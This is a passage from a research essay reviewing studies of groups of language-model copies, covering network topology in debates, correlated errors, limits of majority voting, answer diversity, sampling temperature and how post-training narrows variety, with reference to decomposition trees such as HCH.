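In a separate test, Li and colleagues had one copy of GPT-3.5 and five copies of Mistral 7B judge which of two responses was less harmful, a task at which Mistral 7B was weaker. The group agreed with human judges 67.0 per cent of the time when all five Mistral copies could read GPT-3.5's answers, and 65.8 per cent of the time when only one could. That result depends on a difference in ability between the models, so it has no equivalent in a group made up of copies of one model.

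### The same number of links in different patterns

Li and colleagues changed the number of links along with the pattern, whereas Mason and Watts kept the number fixed. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the design of the map game. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debated for fourteen rounds, each reading exactly two answers per round. In one version, the copies formed a ring and always read the same two neighbours. In another, each had one regular neighbour and one that changed. In a third, both neighbours changed at random every round. A fourth used links that an algorithm had learned from practice questions.

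Average accuracy over five sets of questions was 76.3 per cent for the ring, 77.1 with one changing neighbour, 76.9 with two and 76.3 with the learned links. These differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs on most of the individual sets. Wang and colleagues repeated some comparisons with three other models, including OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Across twelve combinations of model and question set, neither the ring nor a method that adjusted the links to the level of disagreement was reliably more accurate than random neighbours.

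The length of the debate affected how much text the copies used far more than the network did. With random neighbours, stopping after three rounds gave an average accuracy of 77.3 per cent and used about a fifth as much text as the full debate. Stopping early did lower GPT-4.1's accuracy on the school word problems, from 96.0 to 91.3 per cent. For the most part, though, the copies gained what they could from each other early. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier analyses in which long debates between copies of one model did not necessarily do better than a majority vote on the copies' first answers.

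These results contradict the human findings less than they may appear to. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so there are few possible answers to explore, and each copy begins with a complete answer. Some question sets are also too easy to reveal much, such as the school word problems, where GPT-5.6 Luna got 97 to 99 per cent right in every version. In the earlier simulation with the travelling salesperson problem, the network mattered most at intermediate difficulty. A debate about a rugged problem might show an effect that these tests cannot.

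### Copies with different roles

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tracked how one member's answer spread through a group. They used six instances of GPT-3.5, which shared the same weights but had different roles and prompt styles. They took 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, made one member give a wrong answer, and checked whether the group's final answer changed. Then they took 500 questions that the group had got wrong and gave one member the right answer.

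Each network's score measured how often one member's answer changed the outcome, with less weight on members that had many links. For planted errors, the score was up to 19 per cent lower in a chain than in a fully connected group. For planted right answers, it was 10.5 per cent higher in the fully connected group than in the chain. Having fewer links limited the spread of both mistakes and good ideas, and overall accuracy was highest in networks with more links than a chain but fewer than a fully connected group.

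The experiment planted each error in one place, where missing links can keep it from spreading to the rest of the group. If several copies make the same mistake because of their training, the error starts in several places at once, and removing links will not contain it. The advantage of sparse networks could therefore be smaller for identical copies than Shen and colleagues found.

*Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) reports tests of MacNet, a system in which GPT-3.5 agents take turns improving a piece of work. At each link, one agent criticises the current version and another revises it. The next agents receive only the revised version, not the discussion that led to it. The agents had different professional profiles, so they too shared weights but not instructions.

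With about four positions in each network, an irregular network averaged 0.65 over four kinds of task, a fully connected network and a star both averaged 0.63, a chain 0.61 and a tree 0.60. Results varied widely between tasks. The tree scored highest of any arrangement at writing sentences from a list of concepts (0.77), but only 0.34 on multiple-choice questions, where the irregular network scored 0.69. Removing the profiles lowered performance by an average of 3.67 per cent across the arrangements.

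In MacNet's tree, a draft goes out along several branches for revision. No agent splits a question into parts for others to answer, so the tree's low average is not evidence against decomposition trees.

The MacNet researchers also report effective collaboration among more than a thousand agents. *AgentsNet* (2025) reports much worse results for large groups. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, in 81 networks of 20 to 100 agents. Tasks such as agreeing on one value or choosing a leader required the whole network to reach a valid result through messages between neighbours. Although the number of rounds increased with the network's diameter, the success rate fell steadily as the networks grew, and at 100 agents it was close to zero on every task.

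Both results can be true, because the tasks differ in how much damage one failure does. A draft is still usable if one reviser adds nothing, but when neighbours must choose different colours, a single clash makes the whole solution invalid. If each of 100 agents independently did its part correctly 97 per cent of the time, all of them would succeed only about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). A decomposition tree could resemble either task, depending on whether the parent can do without one of the answers.

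### Do groups of models repeat the human pattern?

Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) are more confident than these experiments support. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, their review of research on human, AI and mixed groups, they write that the effects of network structure reappear among language models "with striking fidelity". They mean that efficient networks are good at exploiting known solutions, while less efficient ones preserve variety and do better on difficult problems.

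For groups of models, this claim rests mainly on Shen and colleagues and on MacNet. The agents in both had different roles. Shen and colleagues measured how planted answers spread, and the MacNet scores measure the quality of the finished work. Neither measures how widely a group searched. The map game tests the claim more directly, with copies that had the same instructions, and its results go against it. Copies with a random start earned more when paths were short, and harder maps did not reverse this.

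Hemmatian and colleagues also list Mason and Watts's experiment as evidence for the human pattern, although its result was the opposite. They cite Nisioti and colleagues for the advantage of changing groups without mentioning that this advantage depended on perfect copying.

The review is more persuasive about a danger that human groups do not face, which is that an operator can fill a network with copies of a few nearly identical agents and reduce its variety without anyone noticing. Hemmatian and colleagues expect this to make groups settle on an answer too early. Their tables comparing people with AI agents do not separate studies that used copies with identical instructions from studies that gave each agent a role, so they cannot show how much of the human pattern depends on differences between participants.

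They also describe an experiment on how groups of models form conventions, in which agents meet in pairs and try to use the same name for something. Agents that individually showed no preference for any name could still develop a strong shared preference. A developer who tested one copy at a time would not have found this preference.

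## How alike are copies of one model, compared with different models?

Any agreement between siblings in a decomposition tree comes from the weights and the question they share, because they can't read one another's work as the models in the last section could. Their similarity does the most harm when they fail on the same questions, because asking more than one copy then gives the parent little new information.

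### What an extra estimate is worth

Suppose a parent asks n copies what a tunnel will cost and averages their estimates. Each estimate has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two estimates have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

Independent errors, for which r is 0, would give σ² / n. The effective number of estimates is the number of independent ones that would give an equally reliable average:

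n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Sixteen estimates with an r of 0.5 are equivalent to 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9, independent estimates. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1 / r, so at an r of 0.5 it stays below two. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies it to votes by models from the same family. When r is close to 1, a large family contributes about one independent vote, although a simple count gives it one vote per member.

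Copies that never communicate can still have a high r, because r describes their errors across many questions. If a model tends to underestimate the cost of tunnels and overestimate the cost of stations, its copies will tend to err in the same direction on each question, even though their random draws are independent. The copies may also have an overall bias in addition to this pattern. If their estimates are 20 per cent too low on average across all questions, averaging more of them will not correct it.

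### Why majority voting can stop helping

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem concerns votes between two options. If the voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, a large enough group will almost certainly choose correctly by majority vote.

Suppose that copies of a model are right 80 per cent of the time on 70 per cent of two-option questions, and 13.3 per cent of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 60 per cent (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.133). The table compares majority votes among these copies with votes among independent voters who have a 60 per cent chance of being right on every question.

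| Number of votes | Independent voters | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 69.2% |
| 101 | about 98% | 70.0% |

Extra votes make the answer that most copies give more certain to win. That answer is right on the first group of questions and wrong on the others, so the majority's accuracy levels off at 70 per cent. A test with only three copies would hardly reveal the problem, because the two columns are still almost the same at that size.

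According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), as more independent samples of one model vote, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. This can be lower than the accuracy of a single copy. For example, suppose copies were right 95 per cent of the time on 40 per cent of questions, and 36.7 per cent of the time on the rest, where a wrong answer was the most common. Their average accuracy would be 60 per cent, but a large vote would be right only 40 per cent of the time.

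In the example from the table, when eleven copies all give the same answer, that answer is right only about 49 per cent of the time, because the copies agree more reliably on the questions they get wrong. A unanimous answer from eleven independent voters would be right about 99 per cent of the time.

For right and wrong answers, r is the variance between questions in a copy's chance of being right, divided by p(1 − p), where p is its average accuracy. In the example r is about 0.39. Fortuna and Bertalanič also prove that on two-option questions, voting can change accuracy by at most

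2p(1 − p)(1 − r)

in either direction. At an average accuracy of 60 per cent and an r of 0.9, the most that voting could add is 4.8 percentage points.

They tested their account on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. Groups of up to thirty copies answered mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Voting on the first answers added little, and the results were on average within half a percentage point of the predictions. The copies had to answer before explaining their reasoning, at a temperature of only 0.4, so they had less opportunity to differ than copies that reason at length.

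### Measuring the difference on estimates and test questions

To measure r for estimates, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) gave 15 open models 529 questions asking for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. They measured each error in powers of ten, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. Each model answered each question about 350 times, without seeing other answers.

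The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. Thirty answers from one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.10 independent answers, while thirty from different models would be equivalent to about 1.65 at the measured correlation. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7 per cent. The reduction would have been between 74 and 79 per cent if the copies' errors had been equally large but independent, and had averaged out on each question.

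Using different models helped, but less than the correlations might suggest. Mixtures of five models with similar accuracy had errors 6.6 per cent smaller than groups that each contained copies of only one of those models. None of the 4,928 mixtures the researchers tried was significantly better than the best group of copies. Their other study was slightly more encouraging. In it, a team of five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, produced better estimates than its members did.

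All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones. This pattern accounted for only about 17 per cent of the error shared by copies of the same model, and the remaining errors of different models were still correlated. That may be because the models learned from similar text or because the questions are misleading. Mistakes in the answer key seem to explain little, because removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only about 5 per cent.

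A shared bias of this kind also causes errors in division, where copies answer different questions. Suppose a parent estimates a line's yearly income by multiplying three quantities, and the copies overestimate each one by 50 per cent. The estimate is then about 3.4 times the true income (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). People with different biases might make errors that partly cancel.

Stronger models show a similar gap on test questions with definite answers. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared repeated answers from the best model in a test with answers from six different models whose accuracy ranged from 74 to 86.5 per cent. The error correlation was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the different models. Sixteen answers are therefore equivalent to 1.2 independent answers when they come from the single model, and 2.2 when they come from different models. Chen's wider study,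 from June 2026, covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so correlated errors are not confined to small or old models.

### When models give the same wrong answer

If two models give different wrong answers to the same question, a parent that receives both can at least detect a problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong.

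In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models, mostly with ten options per question, the rate was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance. Chance is a low standard because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent models would tend to choose the same ones.

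Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for these similarities. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced any connection. An operator who buys models from two companies may get much less variety than expected.

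*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also tested models as judges, using one model's answers as the answer key to grade other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the wrong answers they shared with it as correct. This problem should be worse when a parent judges copies of itself.

Agreement on wrong answers can be higher still in a specialised subject. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

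### Questions that every model gets wrong

A parent that can only choose among the answers it receives will fail whenever all of them are wrong. The correlation between pairs of models' errors does not determine how often this happens. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one case, a different model fails on each of the first three questions, and all three fail on the fourth. In another, nobody fails on the first question, and a different pair fails on each of the other three. In both cases, every model fails twice and every pair's errors have zero correlation, but all three models fail together only in the first.

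Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on about 2 per cent. The excess is a small number of problems, so a few errors in the answer key could account for much of it. A test of 18 models on difficult programming problems found a similar excess, but it rested on only five failures.

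Models also failed together more often on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions, once with a list of options and once without. With the options, almost no question defeated every model. Without them, a panel of models graded the answers and found that all the models had failed on the same 10 questions. When there are only a few options, at least one model in a large group is likely to pick the right one, even by guessing. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models would fail together in a decomposition tree, where parents mostly ask open questions.

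### Open-ended answers

Questions such as "What are the risks of this design?" have many acceptable answers, so accuracy cannot show how alike the copies are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the similarity of the answers instead. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1.0. A separate program converted each response into a list of numbers representing its content. The similarity of two responses is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

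When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one example, two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a social media page about success. On this measure, a different model adds only a little more variety than another copy of the same one.

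Two responses can have high similarity even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses, but those pairs mostly answer unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent were above 0.8.

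This explains much, but not all, of the similarity in *Artificial Hivemind*. The original pairs had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new responses from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity within a model was 0.805, so the problem appears to persist in newer models.

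Counting ideas shows more clearly how alike the responses are. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked their 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses included a river. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers, but only 13.6 per cent of the new responses mentioned a weaver. The rest contained many rarer ideas, mostly from five models that often offered several metaphors at once. Among the 617 responses that gave just one metaphor, 85.1 per cent used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the study's twelve topics, so these figures show more agreement than usual.

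For the transit question, a count of distinct risks would be more useful than the average similarity between lists. Ten lists could all mention cost overruns in similar words and still contain one unusual risk each. If the lists contain no unusual risks, asking ten copies has added nothing, even if they word their answers differently.

### Why several samples of the best model can beat a mixture

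Even if different models make less similar errors, combining their answers doesn't always give a better result. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, found that a mixture of six models often did worse than Self-MoA, in which all six answers come from the best model of the group. In both setups, a model then reads all the answers to a request and writes a combined one.

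On a test of following instructions, a judge preferred the mixture's answers to a set of reference answers 59.1 per cent of the time, after adjusting for length. For Self-MoA the rate was 65.7 per cent. On their own, the six models in the mixture scored between 25.4 and 53.1 per cent, with an average of about 37. The mixture scored about 22 points above that average, while Self-MoA scored about 13 points above the best of the six, the only model it used. The mixture gained more from combining answers but still scored lower than Self-MoA because its models were weaker on average.

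Li, Lin and colleagues then varied the models and the temperature to separate quality from variety. On all three sets of questions, better members and more varied answers were both associated with better results, but quality had the larger effect. Self-MoA beat the best mixture by an average of 3.8 percentage points on these sets. That lead depends on the user knowing which of three specialised models is best for each type of question. When Self-MoA had to use one model for every type, the best mixture was ahead by 0.35 points.

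A mixture of similarly able models did not always beat copies of one model. On general knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.4 per cent alone and Qwen2-7B scored 66.2. Six Llama answers combined scored 71.3, six Qwen answers 69.0, and three of each 70.7. Using only Llama was best in this system, but a user who did not know that would have lost only 0.6 points by mixing the two.

These models are old and small by current standards, but Chen's results with newer ones are similar. In 455 groups of three models with unequal accuracy, majority votes were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones. When the models had similar accuracy, mixed groups of three beat three samples from the best model by about 2.7 points, though the lead varied from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the samples. On a mathematics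 test where the models' errors were more alike, the lead fell to 2 points and was not statistically significant.

Self-MoA is therefore good evidence that extra copies can be useful and that replacing them with weaker models can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that similarity between copies is harmless. When one model is clearly better than the rest, copies of it may be the best team available, but a team of equally good models that failed on different questions would be better.

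### How much agreement should we expect?

Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent answers. A common baseline uses only each model's accuracy. If two models are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

The copies in the voting example each have an average accuracy of 60 per cent, so this baseline predicts that they will agree on 52 per cent of questions. They actually agree on about 71 per cent. The copies answer any given question independently, and the extra agreement arises only because some questions are harder for them than others. A baseline that included difficulty would predict the full 71 per cent.

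Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this change to two earlier analyses of multiple-choice questions, including the one by Kim, Garg and colleagues. They used a method from educational testing that gives the probability that model j is right about item i as

Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i)

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. With difficulty included, the models' excess agreement fell sharply, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

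This does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model shares a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement between them almost disappeared, but it returned as they added models from other companies, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models missed. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so a finding of no excess may mean only that the baseline was too flexible.

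The choice of baseline affects the explanation for the errors more than their immediate effect on accuracy. In the voting example, the majority's accuracy stops rising at 70 per cent whether we attribute the errors to the questions or to the model. But replacing some copies with other models could help a great deal if the questions are hard only for this model, and not much if they are hard for every model. Comparing copies with other models on the same questions can distinguish the two cases, but only if some of those models were built differently enough to have different weaknesses.

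### A fair comparison with people

People also make the same mistakes as one another, particularly if they were trained the same way. Ten transport planners who learned forecasting from the same textbook may all overestimate passenger numbers. Comparing ten copies of a model with ten strangers from different professions would therefore exaggerate how unusual copies are.

The available figures suggest that people differ more from one another than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. Citing earlier research, it gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

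| Who answers | Error correlation | Independent answers that sixteen are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| Different small models, estimates (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.591 | 1.6 |
| One strong model, test questions (Chen) | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Different strong models, test questions (Chen) | 0.42 | 2.2 |
| Different models, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 1.3 |
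| Different people, forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.1–0.3 | 2.9–6.4 |

The rows come from different tasks, and the human range comes from different questions than the ones the models answered. The comparison within each of the first two pairs is sound enough, but the gap between models and people could partly reflect the choice of questions.

A fair test would give people and models the same questions in the same form. Members of each group would answer without contact, and the groups would have similar average accuracy. The test would estimate each question's difficulty from both groups, so that a blind spot shared by all the models was not mistaken for a hard question. Any human baseline requires a choice of population, as Jo and colleagues point out, and the right choice depends on what the tree is meant to replace. A tree that stands in for a panel of transport planners should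 be compared with such a panel, with the usual mix of training and experience.

For HCH, the fairest comparison is with one person answering the same question several times, which psychologists call the "crowd within". Fortuna and Bertalanič cite an experiment by Vul and Pashler (2008), in which averaging repeated estimates from one person helped less than averaging estimates from different people. A tree made of copies of Hugh would therefore also lose accuracy because its members are alike, even if each were a perfect copy. Unlike copies of a model, people can remember their earlier answers, so researchers would need to leave a long gap between attempts.

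Human answers are also now difficult to collect because online workers may use language models to write them. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with online workers to measure how much people's responses to three of the open-ended requests vary. They suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and they did not use the submissions as a baseline.

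## Can random sampling restore the variation?

When several copies receive identical prompts, their answers can differ only through random sampling. An experimenter can raise the temperature to make the sampling less predictable, or ask more copies. Both methods help the group find answers that the model has a small chance of giving, but they help little with answers it almost never gives.

### What temperature can change

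Suppose a parent asks copies to name the most serious risk that a transit plan has overlooked. At temperature 1, a copy names cost overruns 90 per cent of the time, flooding 9 per cent, and employers leaving the city centre 1 per cent. If we treat each answer as a single choice, sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The last column of the table uses 1 − (1 − p)^k, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts.

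| Temperature | Cost overruns | Flooding | Employers leaving | Chance that at least one of 100 copies names employers leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 63% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% | over 99.9% |

A higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely at every point in an answer, so a copy will probably write nonsense before it names an unusual risk. Suppose that at one point in a sentence, at a temperature of 1, the only suitable word has a probability of 99.9 per cent and 10,000 unsuitable words share the other 0.1 per cent equally. At a temperature of 2, the unsuitable words together have a probability of about 76 per cent.

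Even a high temperature is unlikely to produce an answer that has a negligible probability. If a copy names a fourth risk once in a billion answers, the chance that at least one of 100 copies names it is 1 in 10 million. At a temperature of 2, each copy would still name it only about once in 43,000 answers. Random sampling can make a copy draw on different parts of what it has learned, but it can't supply information the copy lacks, such as the news that a large employer has just bought land outside the city.

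### One success or a majority

Coverage, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct, is useful only if someone can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer can run tests on every attempted repair, so one rare success is enough. But in a vote, an answer that only one copy in a hundred gives will lose to any common error, and adding copies makes that loss more certain.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how coverage grows when a model makes up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. They generated N attempts, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that k attempts chosen from the N would include at least one of them:

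1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, three attempts chosen at random include a correct one 53 per cent of the time. Coverage is the average of this figure over all the problems.

| Task | Model | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults in software | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
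| Competition mathematics | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Programming contests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Programming contests | Eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

When Brown and colleagues ran the software test, the best system fixed 43 per cent of the faults in one attempt, but a weaker model could beat it with 250 attempts. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

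The last row of the table shows a real case of negligible probability. Brown and colleagues suspect the Pythia models saw too little code in training. The same family did well on mathematics, although guessing may explain some of that success. Mathematics problems often have short numerical answers, which a model can guess correctly in 10,000 attempts, while a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

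Coverage usually grew smoothly, and Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks it roughly followed

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

with a and b fitted to each model and task. A curve of this form through the two software results would reach only about 65 per cent after 1,000 attempts, so each further gain costs many more attempts than the last. The easier problems fall early, and those that remain are ones on which the model rarely succeeds.

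Without a reliable checker, most of the benefit disappears. On competition mathematics, the coverage of another model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rose from 82.9 per cent with 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers by majority vote and with a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

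An imperfect checker can also accept a large share of wrong answers when correct answers are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of attempts are correct, and a checker accepts every correct attempt but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. About half the answers it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts the copies make. Even software tests have faults. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3 per cent of the software problems, running the tests twice on the same repair could give different results. On 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions known to be correct.

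A parent in a decomposition tree has no test for an overlooked risk, and an unusual answer may look like a mistake. The parent can keep every risk any copy mentions, but then it has to select the ones that deserve attention.

### How training narrows the range

Part of the similarity between copies comes from post-training, the further training that turns a base model, trained on general text, into a useful assistant or problem solver. One common method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives the model problems with checkable answers and makes it more likely to generate the text that led to correct ones.

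In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training. The table shows how Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, did on 821 mathematics problems not used in its training.

| Training steps | Correct with one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
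| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement in single-attempt success came in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, single-attempt success rose by 3.2 percentage points and coverage fell by 4.4 points. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models and in programming and visual problems. On one set of 30 competition problems, the base model solved 23 at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

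Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as unpredictable as the base model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed lower than the base model's. The base model did worse at temperatures above 1 because its text became less coherent.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirms the pattern in two smaller Qwen models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes what the pattern means, arguing that ordinary coverage includes correct answers reached by luck. When an attempt also needed valid reasoning to count as correct, training improved coverage at every number of attempts.

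Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' results on mathematics, but they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school word problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the base model solved, and for 23 of the 25 the trained model solved. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

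*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also qualifies Yue and colleagues' conclusion. It followed individual problems through training and found that the model learned to solve some that it had failed 256 times before. The model stopped solving a larger number, so total coverage hid the new successes. Some researchers think that longer training on less familiar tasks would produce more new successes. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, the current consensus is that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, but may produce new ones on problems just beyond what the base model can do.

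For most decomposition trees, the trained model is the better choice. In Yue and colleagues' tests, base models caught up with trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, and a parent that asks ten copies will get more correct answers from the trained model. The loss of variation matters when a system makes a very large number of attempts and can check them all.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from the worked answers of a stronger one, did increase coverage. Iterated amplification can pass on solutions that copies reach by working together, but it has no stronger model to learn from, so it is unlikely to supply methods that the copies never find.

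### A preference for familiar answers

Post-training can also narrow open-ended answers because much of it relies on people's ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better. In the 6,874 pairs of answers they examined, both answers had the same correctness rating, but raters tended to find the more typical one (the one a base model gives a higher probability) more helpful. The raters may have had good reasons, since the pairs were matched only on correctness and typical wording can also be clearer.

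If several answers are equally good, the theory predicts that training turns the base model's probability p for each one into a probability proportional to

p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α measures how much raters favour typical text, and β measures how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. If three equally good answers have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a γ of 5 changes these to about 92, 7 and 1 per cent. A slight preference for one answer can therefore become a near certainty, much as it would at a very low temperature.

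We can't expect raising the temperature fivefold to reverse this, because the formula applies to whole answers, while the temperature setting applies to each small piece of text. The formula also applies only to answers of equal quality, and a temperature high enough to bring back the good alternatives would bring back many bad ones too.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the request instead. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks one copy for, say, five answers and the probability of each. The user can pick one of the answers at random, or ask only for answers that the model gives a low probability. This can help even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate, as long as the answers differ.

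In tests with poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking for one answer at a time. The measure was one minus the average similarity between answers, so some of the gain could reflect wording rather than ideas. But people also rated the answers as more varied. The table shows their average ratings of pairs of answers, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different).

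| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for simple questions with many correct answers. Allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities when asked simply for many answers, and 87.2 per cent when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 per cent. Asking for probabilities seems to help with some creative tasks, but it is not reliably better than asking for a plain list.

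When one copy writes a list of answers, it can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, whereas separate copies may all give the most likely answer. A parent that wants ten different risks may therefore do better to ask one copy for all ten than to ask ten copies for one each. However, Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

They also tested a model at several stages of post-training. The base model's poems had a variety score of 45.4 per cent. With ordinary requests, the score was 20.8 per cent after the model was trained on example answers and 10.8 per cent after it was trained on people's preferences. Verbalized sampling kept the score at around 30 per cent throughout. Much of the lost variety was therefore still in the weights, and a different request could bring it out. Changing the temperature as well improved the results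 further.

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether variety improves results. They had two models write 1,000 competition mathematics problems each, then trained smaller models on the problems and on solutions from another model. The smaller models' average score on three mathematics tests was 32.8 per cent before this training. It fell to 30.6 per cent when the problems came from single requests, but rose to 34.3 per cent with plain lists and 36.1 per cent with verbalized sampling.

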